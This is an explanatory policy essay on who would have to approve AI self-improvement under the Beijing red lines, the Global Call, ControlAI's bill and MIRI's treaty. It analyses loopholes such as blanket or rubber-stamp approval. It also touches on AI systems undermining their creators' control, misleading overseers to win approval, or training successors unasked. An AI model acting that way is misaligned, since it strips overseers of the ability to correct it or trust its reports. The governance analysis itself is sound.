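# Who would have to approve AI self-improvement under published red lines and draft treaties

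## The texts compared and the questions an approval clause must answer

In AI policy, self-improvement means an AI system making itself, or a successor system, more capable. The worry is that systems that can do this could advance faster than people can check them. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and a British member of parliament have proposed texts that would forbid self-improvement, either outright or without prior consent. The approver is the person or body whose consent is required, and the approval clause is the wording that lifts the prohibition once the approver has agreed, such as "without explicit human approval". The texts share a view of the danger but differ considerably over whether the approver should be any human being, a national regulator or an international agency.

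### Five texts and their legal force

The oldest text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, Fu Ying. The statement lists five red lines, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that nobody should allow. Self-improvement without human approval falls under the first. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the statement as "enacted" because IDAIS adopted it, although no legislature has done so.

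The British-based campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, in October 2024. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks) for at least 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. The first phase includes a restriction on AIs improving other AIs. The plan is advocacy, and ControlAI has since tried to turn it into law country by country. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the resulting policy briefs, which propose a ban on automated AI research (AI systems designing, training and testing AI systems) and a licensing system for advanced AI.

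The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an open letter that two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. They urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, but the letter does not settle what those lines should be. Self-improvement appears only among the examples in the accompanying questions and answers, where the organisers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line.

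Two months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a model treaty. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles. Its Technical Governance Team framed the treaty as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. No state has joined the treaty, so it binds no one. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it right away, and sketches a slower route through information sharing and voluntary commitments.

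The most recent text, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, is drafted as a statute. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to the British parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not back the ban but were exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence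 ban, No 10 says no*.

None of the five texts is binding, and they would bind different parties if governments adopted them. The British bill would apply directly to individuals and companies and be enforced through the criminal courts. MIRI's treaty would place duties on states, which would then have to impose them on developers in their territory. Other draft agreements let development go ahead until an assessor objects, or suspend it for a set time.

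### A ladder of cases

AI researchers use the word self-improvement for different things. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sorted the uses by what changes, which can be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, objective, architecture or code. Ordinary training counts as self-improvement under this scheme, because a model updates its own parameters on data and goals that people have fixed. More advanced forms include models that write their own practice problems or grade their own answers, and Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, call synthetic data and AI graders standard building blocks of leading models. The most advanced form, which they described as theoretical, is a system that designs successively more capable versions of itself. A ban on self-improvement in the widest sense would stop machine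 learning altogether, while a ban on only the most advanced form would have stopped nothing that Weston and Foerster could point to in 2025.

Anyone who wants to know whose consent a developer needs will get further by sorting the cases according to who decides what happens next. Four cases make a ladder:

1. A person uses AI to write code. An engineer needs a faster way of feeding data into a training run, asks a model for a program, reads it and puts it to use.
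2. AI runs experiments that people choose. Researchers decide to compare four training recipes; AI agents write the scripts, launch the runs and report the scores.
3. AI chooses the experiments and runs them. Researchers ask for a model that is better at mathematics, and the agents decide what to try, what to drop and what to try after that.
4. AI trains its successor without being asked. Nobody set the task, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

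All four cases could end with the same improved model, with identical parameters, but a person decides less at each step up from one case to the next.

An approval clause lifts a prohibition, so it matters only for acts that the prohibition covers. If a text prohibits only self-improvement with no human involvement, a laboratory whose agents pick and run their own experiments all year needs nobody's consent, because a researcher typed in the original goal. If the prohibition also covers research in which AI chooses the experiments, that laboratory needs approval, but a competitor whose staff pick from a list drawn up by agents does not. If it covers any use of AI in development, every programmer with a coding assistant needs permission. One commenter on the online announcement of *A Narrow Path* argued that a rule against AIs improving other AIs would be too unpopular to implement or, if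 its drafters softened it, too weak to be useful.

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not count AI research as automated research if "a natural person" has specified or approved each material stage in advance. That person can be an employee. A developer can therefore bring its research into the permitted category by having a manager approve the agents' plan before each stage, even if the agents do exactly the same work as before, and no official has to approve anything. How well this approval works as a check depends on whether the manager understands the plan and could realistically refuse it.

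A rule that requires human involvement also does little to address the concerns of those who, like ControlAI, object to self-improving superintelligence itself. Weston and Foerster want people to take part in every step of AI research, rather than have AI improve itself with no human in the loop. They think this is safer because people get more chances to steer, but they expect it to end, if it succeeds, in a superintelligence that can improve itself.

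### Five questions for every text

Comparing the clauses requires asking the same questions about each: who approves, which act needs approval, when, in what form, and what happens if approval is missing.

The main question about an approver is whether they have a stake in the decision. If a clause accepts approval from any human, the engineer who wants to run the experiment can approve it. A national regulator is outside the company, but its government may still want the country's companies to win. MIRI's draft addresses this by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to consent to the larger training runs it still permits, so either rival can refuse.

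The act is harder to pin down than it looks. A prohibition can attach to what a system is able to do, to what it does, or to what people do with it. The Beijing red line concerns ability. A model that could rewrite its own training code might cross it while sitting unused on a disk. The British bill creates offences for people who engage in certain activities. MIRI's training rules turn on a compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. For those rules the ladder hardly matters: a run over the threshold needs approval whether an engineer or an AI agent designed it, and a run under it does not. (MIRI has separate restrictions on research to catch improvements that need little computation.)

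Approval can come before development starts, before training, before the developer uses the finished model internally, or before public release. Other industries commonly require it before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now before the US Congress, as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A licence is permission that a regulator grants before an activity may start and can later withdraw. Approval only at release would come late for self-improvement, because a developer can use an unreleased model to develop its successor, and that successor to develop the next, before applying to release any of them. In its policy briefs, ControlAI asks for an earlier check, in which companies demonstrate before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

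An approval clause must also specify whether the approver has to consent case by case or can give blanket approval, which is one consent in advance for a whole class or period of actions. Suppose the head of a laboratory signs a memo on 1 January allowing the company's agents to modify training code until December. The memo would probably satisfy a clause that requires only "explicit human approval", because it is explicit and a human wrote it, yet thousands of changes could follow that no person ever looked at. The British bill requires approval before each material stage, which seems to exclude such a memo but leaves room for dispute about what a material stage is. Developers will have good commercial reasons to prefer blanket approval, because agents can propose experiments much faster than people can read them.

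The consequences of proceeding without approval range from very little to prison. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to lose access to global markets if their regulations fell short of common standards, which would affect an offending company only indirectly. Under the British bill, an individual who breaks the ban on automated AI research could face a life sentence, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In MIRI's draft the consequences are between states, starting with inquiries and extra monitoring and extending, as a last resort, to targeted military action.

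### Oversight, notification and verification

Some of the safeguards in these texts look like approval but are something else. Building a house extension illustrates the differences. Planning permission is approval, because the owner may not start until the council agrees. A site manager who watches the builders and can tell them to stop provides oversight. If the owner must write to the council with the starting date but may start whatever the council thinks, that is notification. An inspector who measures the finished walls against the plans carries out verification.

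A good way to tell an approver from an overseer or a notified authority is to look at what happens when they don't respond. The work has to wait for an approver's reply, but it goes ahead if an overseer or a notified authority doesn't react, and it may or may not be lawful.

In MIRI's draft, a single training run involves notification, approval, oversight and verification. The developer notifies an international technical body of the run and submits its code, data and estimated computation. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run. The technical body oversees the training and can pause it if the findings are alarming. Checks on chip use and short-notice inspections help the parties verify that nobody has secretly trained a forbidden model.

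In the Beijing statement, notification, verification and consent are further apart and easier to confuse. Its signatories want governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and want an international audit of national rules. Registration is notification, though the signatories also want it to give governments ways to stem the operation of dangerous models. The audit is verification. The red line itself requires only the consent of a human, whom it does not identify. Nothing in the statement makes registering a training run with a government equivalent to getting its permission.

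IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* is harder to classify. Under it, each developer of frontier AI has to show the authorities in its own country that its systems will stay within limits like the ones agreed in Beijing. This is approval by a national regulator if an authority has to accept the demonstration before work can continue, but only notification if the developer just has to submit it.

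## Approval by an unspecified human: the 2024 Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang (a former president of Baidu) and Stuart Russell convened the meeting, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, the research centre Russell founded at Berkeley. The four scientists wanted Western and Chinese researchers to agree on the worst risks from AI before governments negotiated about them.

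Five months later, the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes two days at the Aman Summer Palace hotel. On the first day, the participants compared research agendas and possible regulatory regimes, and ended with the consensus statement. On the second, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm but does not name them.

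Most of the 24 signatories were academics, but IDAIS also lists Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. If a developer can give the approval that the statement requires, people in positions like theirs would give it. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines at the meeting, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

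### The wording

Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", IDAIS's Beijing statement rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends the red line to exact copies and to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". None of the other four red lines has an approval clause, so nobody's consent would make it acceptable, for instance, for an AI system to give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction.

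The red line concerns what a system is *able to* do, so read literally, its approval clause requires that the system be unable to improve itself without a person's approval. Suppose a laboratory gives its agents the passwords they need to start training runs, and a manager approves every run beforehand. The agents could still start a run without asking, so on this reading the laboratory crossed the line when it handed over the passwords, even if every run so far was approved. A laboratory whose staff keep the passwords and start each run themselves does not cross the line.

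The sentence could also be read more loosely, so that a developer may build a system that improves itself freely as long as somebody approved giving it that ability. The grammar barely allows this. One decision at the design stage would then license everything the system did to itself afterwards, and it is hard to see what the word "autonomous" in the heading would still forbid. FAR.AI's account is closer to the stricter reading. It describes the signatories as wanting to prohibit the development of systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve, and it omits the approval clause, as if needing a human's approval were what makes a system not autonomous.

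The word *copy* covers more than a model that sends its own parameters to a computer its owners do not control, which is probably what the signatories had in mind. An agent that starts twenty more instances of its own model to share out a job also makes exact copies, and this is an ordinary way to run a team of agents. The statement also doesn't say how large a change must be to count as *improve*, so it is unclear whether the word covers a model that rewrites its training code to run 1% faster, or one that writes itself better instructions without any training.

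The extension to new systems closes a loophole, since a model that trains a different and better model has not, strictly speaking, improved itself. It covers only systems of "similar or greater" ability, so a large model needs no approval to train a much weaker one that runs on a phone. "Creating" could mean doing the whole job or contributing to it. The difference matters to a laboratory whose researchers choose the experiments and whose agents run them, because those agents do only part of the job.

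The word *explicit* rules out consent inferred from silence, but it does not require the person consenting to understand the proposal. The red line on deception helps a little, because under it no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its capacity to cross the other lines. However, a single misleading report, which might be enough to obtain approval, would not obviously breach it.

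The word *human* clearly excludes another AI, so a company could not satisfy the clause by having one model approve another's proposals. The signatories did not specify whether the person has to be an employee, an official or an expert, or whether one person is enough. The clause must imply that the person has some kind of authority over the system. Read literally, it would accept the approval of a thief who steals a model and orders it to improve itself, which the signatories can hardly have meant, since the statement opens with the risks of misuse as well as those of losing control. But a research director has that kind of authority as much as a minister does.

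### What "assistance" adds

The Beijing clause requires both human approval and human assistance, just as a rule that nobody boards without a ticket and a passport requires travellers to have both. A person who approves an improvement but does not assist with it has therefore met only one of the two conditions. A lawyer could argue that the clause forbids only improvement that lacks both approval and assistance, but then an engineer who secretly helped an AI system improve itself would make the improvement permissible merely by helping.

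The statement does not say how much human help counts as assistance. Suppose a system designs, trains and tests its own successor, and people supply only the chips and a one-line goal. If that counts as assistance, the condition adds almost nothing, because practically every training run uses hardware that people built and pay for. It would rule out little besides a system that obtained computers by itself, for example by breaking into them.

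If assistance means taking part in the research, by choosing experiments or checking code, the red line would forbid fully automated AI research even if every government approved it, because the clause requires assistance as well as approval. Weston and Foerster's proposal to keep people involved in every step of AI research would fit this reading well, but an AI company whose agents work unattended through the night would not.

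On a third interpretation, which fits the words "able to" better, the system must need a person's help to finish the job, so that it has to stop if that person refuses. The help might be as simple as entering a password, but its timing matters. A laboratory that releases computing time one run at a time can refuse the next run, while one that hands over a year's supply along with the goal has nothing left to withhold, so its refusal would no longer stop the system. Whether "chips and a goal" satisfy the condition therefore depends on how the laboratory delivers the chips.

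This is the most sensible of the three, but the statement doesn't require developers to adopt it. The signatories did not define "assistance", so a company could defend the weakest version without contradicting the text.

### Whose approval

On one reading, which could be called the developer reading, anyone with proper authority over a system can approve, including an employee of the company that built it. On the public-approver reading, approval has to come from outside the company. This reading is appealing because the signatories called for registers, regulators and audits alongside their red lines, and it would be odd to call for all of these if developers could give themselves approval.

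The list of red lines counts against the public-approver reading. The signatories wrote "human" in the line on self-improvement, but in the line on deception they wrote that AI systems must not be able to mislead "designers or regulators". They therefore had regulators in mind when drafting the list, and named them where they meant them. The word "approval" appears nowhere else in the statement, so a public approver can only be inferred from the enforcement measures.

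The first of those measures, registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds, would give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Those levers apply only once a model exists, so a government could shut down a model that had improved itself, but the developer would not have needed the government's consent beforehand. The thresholds make the registry an even less likely approver, because the red line covers every AI system while registration covers only large ones. Self-improvement by a small, unregistered system would still need someone's approval, which the registry could not give.

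The signatories wanted domestic regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements to prevent crossing these red lines". Regulators would therefore enforce the rule that a human must approve self-improvement, but they would not have to give the approval themselves. A regulator could meet the Beijing standard by ordering every AI company to appoint a member of staff to sign off acts of self-improvement. The statement does not rule out a licensing scheme in which the regulator issues the approvals itself, but the signatories did not ask for one.

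The international audit, on which a country's access to global markets would depend, is even further removed from individual cases. The auditors would review laws and would have no reason to examine a particular company's plan to let a model train its successor. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions, whose task would likewise be enforcement, through "mechanisms to ensure red lines are not crossed".

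The best evidence for a public approver is the burden of proof in the statement's proposals on measurement. Developers should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Someone must judge whether the demonstration is convincing, and letting developers judge their own would largely defeat the purpose, but the signatories did not name the judge. More importantly, judging whether a system will cross the line is a separate role from giving the consent that keeps an improvement on the permitted side of it. A company could meet the burden by proving that its model cannot start a training run until the head of research agrees, and a judge who accepted that proof would be accepting the head of research as the approver.

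The developer reading therefore better describes what the signatories wrote, even if some of them hoped for more. Leaving the human unspecified may have made it easier for Chinese and Western scientists to agree on a common text, since a public approver would have raised the question of which government's approval counts. The organisers of the Global Call took up this red line in 2025, so the same question arises for their version.

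### What the later statements changed

The scientists met again in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. This time they specified who must receive the developer's demonstration. Under IDAIS's Venice statement, a frontier developer must show "domestic authorities" that its systems will respect the Beijing red lines or similar ones. The signatories also proposed early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, a developer should submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe.

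The domestic authority now judges compliance, a role the Beijing signatories gave to no one. Whether it also approves self-improvement depends on what the developer must prove. Suppose a company wants its model to train a successor in ten rounds, with a research director approving each round. The Venice signatories did not rewrite the Beijing red line, so the company has to show the authority that its model will not improve itself without human approval and assistance. It can do this by showing that no round begins until the director has signed and released the computers. Once the authority is satisfied, the director can approve each round without notifying it.

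The Venice statement goes further in one sentence, which says that for models above the early-warning thresholds, states "could require that independent experts approve a developer's safety case" before further training or deployment. In a state that did so, this would be approval in the full sense, because the company could not begin its next training run until outside experts, not necessarily officials, had agreed. The wording is weaker than for regular testing, which the statement says states "should mandate". The experts would approve the case for the system's safety, and one accepted case might cover all ten rounds. A developer that improved a model without training it, by giving it better tools or instructions, would not need their approval until deployment. The statement's outline of the framework mentions safety cases only "prior to deploying" a model, which suggests that the signatories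 had not settled how early the check should come.

The Venice statement also proposed an international body that would bring national safety authorities together, help audit their regulations and make sure that states adopt measures such as model registration. Like the audit proposed in Beijing, this body would supervise states. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, signed the Venice statement, so the idea that outside experts might delay a training run had some support inside the companies it would affect.

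The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. According to IDAIS's summary, the resulting statement calls for safety assurance from developers, systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of its newsletter on AI safety in China, describes the proposed red lines as "behavioral". Both descriptions suggest a shift from what systems can do to what they do. A rule about behaviour is easier to check from records, and the laboratory that gave its agents the passwords would comply with it, provided the agents never used them without asking. Neither summary mentions self-improvement or anyone who could approve it, and verification by an international body is again a check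 on compliance.

Concordia AI found much of the Shanghai statement familiar, but considered one element new: the signatories' claim that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. If the claim is right, approval is less reliable whenever it depends on a model's own description of its proposed changes, whoever the approver is.

Self-improvement did come up elsewhere in Shanghai that week. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned the World AI Conference that an AI system in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans could not predict or control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the dialogue's hosts, published a risk framework with Concordia AI. It lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among the dangers for which developers should set red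 lines and early-warning indicators. The framework is a guideline for developers, so a company that wants to automate its research would apply it to itself.

The fifth dialogue in the series shifted to attacks that AI makes possible. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration's full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. It contains no red line on self-improvement, and loss of control over autonomous systems appears only at the end, as one of the future risks.

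The London signatories were nevertheless blunter about developers' authority than the Beijing signatories. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to put these into a legal compact, because voluntary commitments alone were not enough. For models that might help people make biological weapons, they proposed giving authorities early access, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Someone who favours the public-approver reading could cite that phrase as a sign of the group's direction, but it is weak evidence about the Beijing clause because it concerns biological risks and comes two years later. Early access also would not give authorities a veto over a model, and the legal compact would operate before release, by which time a developer could have used the model to build its successor.

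The London statement observes that frontier systems already complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. This bears on the assistance condition. If assistance means doing part of the research, the part left for people is shrinking, and a developer could go from substantial human help to a token amount without ever deciding to cross a line.

Outside the series, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most prominent Beijing signatories, joined about 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The body would enforce safety standards, according to Reuters (2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). Both men therefore want a public authority above the developers, but such a body could enforce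 standards by inspecting companies and penalising them afterwards, without requiring them to get its consent before they begin.

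## Authorization in the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a letter of four short paragraphs, names nobody who could approve a forbidden activity. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control", but leaves out the Beijing red line on self-improvement. A reworded version of that red line appears only in the questions and answers on the campaign's website.

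The Global Call for AI Red Lines commits its signatories to little. They accepted that an agreement on red lines should be reached by the end of 2026, that it should have robust enforcement, and that every provider of advanced AI should answer to shared thresholds. Shared thresholds matter for signatories in the industry because they are hard to reconcile with each company choosing its own limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed as an organisation. None of them promised to seek permission before letting a model work on its successor.

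The organisers caution that the answers on the website may not capture every signatory's views, and that scientists and diplomats would still have to define the actual red lines. In the online discussion after the launch, however, one organiser said the answers made it "pretty clear what people are signing on for". The written caveats are the better guide, because a signatory could have relied on them.

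The same discussion helps explain why the letter is so general. The organisers avoided the word "extinction" because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Naming an approver might also have deterred signatories, since a former president and an employee of an AI company would not necessarily choose the same one, but this is a guess about the organisers' motives.

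### The reworded red line

The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists, among its examples of possible red lines, a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this to a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists, evidently the one reached in Beijing. However, the scientists in Beijing agreed to different wording, and the differences mostly favour developers.

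The Global Call drops the Beijing condition that a human assist with the improvement as well as approve it. A company whose agents choose and run every experiment for a month could comply with the new wording if a manager signed a form at the start. Under the old wording, it would at least have had to argue that supplying chips and a goal counts as help.

The organisers also added the word *significantly*. A model that rewrites its training code to run 1% faster would probably no longer need permission. But if it did this every week, the code would run about 68% faster after a year without any one step looking significant. The organisers do not explain whether to judge each step or the total. The word qualifies only improvement, so there is still no minimum for copying.

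The organisers also left out the Beijing extension to new systems with similar or greater abilities. This omission is less obvious but may matter more, because it reopens the loophole for a model that trains a separate, better one. Companies usually get a more capable model by training a new one, so the loophole would exempt much of what people mean by AI self-improvement.

*Authorization* suggests more clearly than *approval* that the person consenting must have the authority to do so. But a company can give its own staff that authority, since the example doesn't require the person to work outside the company.

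Elsewhere on the page, the organisers paraphrase the Beijing line as restricting systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight is a weaker condition than authorization, but they apparently treated the two as interchangeable.

The organisers have revised the page since the launch but have not changed the example on self-replication. Its wording in July 2026 matched the original, which a reader had copied into the online discussion. By July the organisers had added examples on children's safety and superhuman persuasion, and had expanded the one on cyberattacks from a single sentence into a description of particular kinds of attack.

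### Permission for a capability or for an act

The wording is puzzling because it bans a capability but makes an exception for authorization, and people authorize acts rather than capabilities. The authorization could apply to the system improving itself or to the developer building the system.

If the authorization requirement applies to the system's act, the example would work like the stricter reading of the Beijing line. A company would have to build its systems so that they could not begin any improvement until a person approved it. That person could be an employee, but the rule would still constrain the company because it would have to build in this control.

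The authorization could instead apply to the developer's act, so that one permission to build a system covers whatever the system later does to itself. The Beijing wording hardly allowed this interpretation, but the organisers made it easier by adding "development and deployment", which are things that people do. Under this interpretation, the effect of the ban would depend on who, exactly, must give permission. Somebody at a company approves every model it builds, so if an employee's consent counts, the ban would forbid nothing that companies do now. It would have force only if the permission had to come from outside the company.

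The word order favours reading the red line as a ban on systems that can improve themselves without permission, since "without explicit human authorization" directly follows "improving themselves". The organisers' definition of red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances" also favours this reading. Such a ban could hold in all circumstances because the lack of permission is part of what it forbids, whereas a ban that a permit could lift would not meet the definition.

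The campaign's supporters have used more than one version. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, divides red lines into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave. For the second kind, developers must design a system never to cross the line, "even if explicitly instructed to do so". This is hard to reconcile with an exception for authorization. If an authorization can lift the prohibition but an instruction cannot, the difference is presumably who gives it. The essay mentions "unauthorised instructions" and an "unauthorised user", but does not identify who would count as authorised.

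The essay's red line on self-replication prohibits an AI system from "copying or improving itself without human approval". The essay says this may be easier to define than, for instance, a ban on seeking power, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council took the same approach in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, proposing that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Their list did not include self-improvement.

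An inspector could use a company's records to check whether it had followed a rule about acts. To enforce a rule about capability, the inspector would have to find out what the model *could* do, which depends on where it is running. The same model might be able to retrain itself on a company's computing cluster but not on a laptop. A ban on development is even harder to enforce, because a developer often cannot tell before training a model what it will be able to do.

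However, a breach of a rule about acts may be discovered too late. The OECD essay argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, and that developers should therefore prove in advance that their systems will stay within the red lines. It adds that developers probably cannot prove this for many current systems based on language models. If regulators applied that standard to the website's example, a company might have to stop work on a leading model even though its managers, and perhaps its government, were willing to authorise whatever the model did.

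### Three levels of enforcement

The organisers expect a combination of a treaty, national governments and an international technical body to enforce the red lines. These are the natural places to look for an approver of AI self-improvement.

The treaty would harmonise the rules, so companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would turn it into domestic law and set up regulators to license advanced AI systems, carry out audits and punish violations. The technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could develop auditing methods and verify that companies and countries comply. The organisers do not make any of the three responsible for authorising self-improvement.

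National regulators come closest to being the approving body, because a licence is a form of approval. But the organisers describe licences for AI systems, and a company with a licensed system may still want to let that system modify itself. Whether the company would need further approval depends on the terms of the licence, which the organisers do not discuss. If the authorization in their example is permission to build a self-improving system, a licence could provide it, though the organisers do not say so.

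All three levels could work as described without any official approving an act of self-improvement. In one such case, a treaty forbids self-improvement without explicit human authorization, and a country copies the words into its law. The national regulator licenses a company's model after an audit. The company's head of research then signs an order allowing the model to redesign its own training, and international inspectors later find the order in the company's files and report no violation.

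The organisers say that any future treaty should also have an independent body, appointed by the member states, to oversee its implementation. They don't propose that this body approve AI self-improvement, although it would be an obvious choice for that role.

### Objections about clarity and rubber stamps

The organisers announced the call on an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. One critic there complained that almost none of the call's examples drew a clear line. The critic argued that models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, with no natural point at which everyone would agree that a model had crossed the line. The critic illustrated this with absurd red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that take water from communities short of it. The critic also feared conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had supported very different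 things.

An organiser replied that the call was only the first step and that finding the best red lines would be the second. Where no natural threshold exists, governments can create one. The organiser compared this to nuclear power and aviation, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophe might be 1 in 10,000 per year. That number is arbitrary, but having a limit matters more than its exact value. A technical body could define the AI thresholds and update them as the science changed. The organiser conceded that the call's breadth could look evasive and that negotiating the actual lines might be painful.

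This comparison addresses the worry that any threshold would be arbitrary. It is weaker on measurement, because "significantly improving" has no unit, unlike a chance of failure per year. The organiser offered a more precise alternative, borrowed from OpenAI's safety framework. One version of OpenAI's threshold was a model that produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and kept this up for several months. The organisers' later research agenda presents it alongside a threshold from Anthropic, under which the effective computation behind the world's best model would grow about 1,000 times in a year. Anthropic estimated past growth at roughly 35 times a year, so its threshold meant two years of progress in one.

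Both thresholds are clearer than the example on the website, but they measure the speed of research, and a company might confirm that it had reached OpenAI's only after months of very rapid progress. Neither has an approval clause. Under OpenAI's framework, as the organiser quoted it, the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and it could then resume without anyone's authorization. OpenAI would also decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

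Another commenter noted that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, so a red line would presumably have to target fully autonomous self-improvement. But a company could get around such a red line by having a person approve whatever the AI decided, and the commenter doubted that this would slow progress much, "especially at very aggressive labs". The commenter wondered whether regulators would need to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research was, or should instead limit what AI agents could do in practice, such as running a small business.

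The organiser had already explained that the line on self-improvement was meant to catch the precursors of superintelligence. That explains why the line exists but doesn't answer the objection. If a company's agents propose 500 experiments a day, a manager who spends all eight hours reviewing them has less than a minute for each. All 500 could go ahead with explicit human authorization even if the manager understood none of them.

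Experts shared this concern at the Athens Roundtable, which The Future Society, one of the two groups behind the call, convened in London in December 2025. There, 76 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed red lines in private. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants expected governments and AI companies to claim that "superficial human oversight" satisfied a red line, arguing that their country had to win the AI race. In the discussion of military AI, they noted that it would always be difficult to verify whether a person was merely rubber-stamping a step that a model had chosen.

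### What has happened since the launch

One of the red lines the experts at the roundtable discussed was an outright ban on systems that update their own parameters in real time, with no exception for human consent. They did not try to repair the authorization clause. The Future Society describes the ban as an idea with notable support, not a consensus. The ban would be stricter than the website's example, because no manager or minister could lift it, but it would cover less. For example, it would not cover agents that spent three weeks training a new model, because they would not be updating themselves in real time.

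The participants looked to national AI safety institutes to set workable thresholds for self-improvement. Those thresholds would determine when a rule applies, but not who may permit something above them. The participants also discussed a system in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to check AI models against them. Developers that failed could lose their operating licences. These certifiers could in principle become approvers, but the roundtable gave them only the task of certifying models, and nobody in the published account proposed that a company should ask their permission before automating its research.

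The organisers' research agenda also has no project on who should authorise self-improvement. The organisers invite work on verification, on emergency responses when somebody crosses a red line, and on legal drafting, for which they suggest MIRI's draft treaty as a starting point. They held six workshops in five countries in the first six months, and report that loss of control came up as an unacceptable risk in every one.

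The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society moved closer to a public approver in September 2026, when they joined a third group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, "until it can be done safely". It objects that AI companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and calls for governments to create a common, independently verified threshold. It also calls for an independent authority that would make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company.

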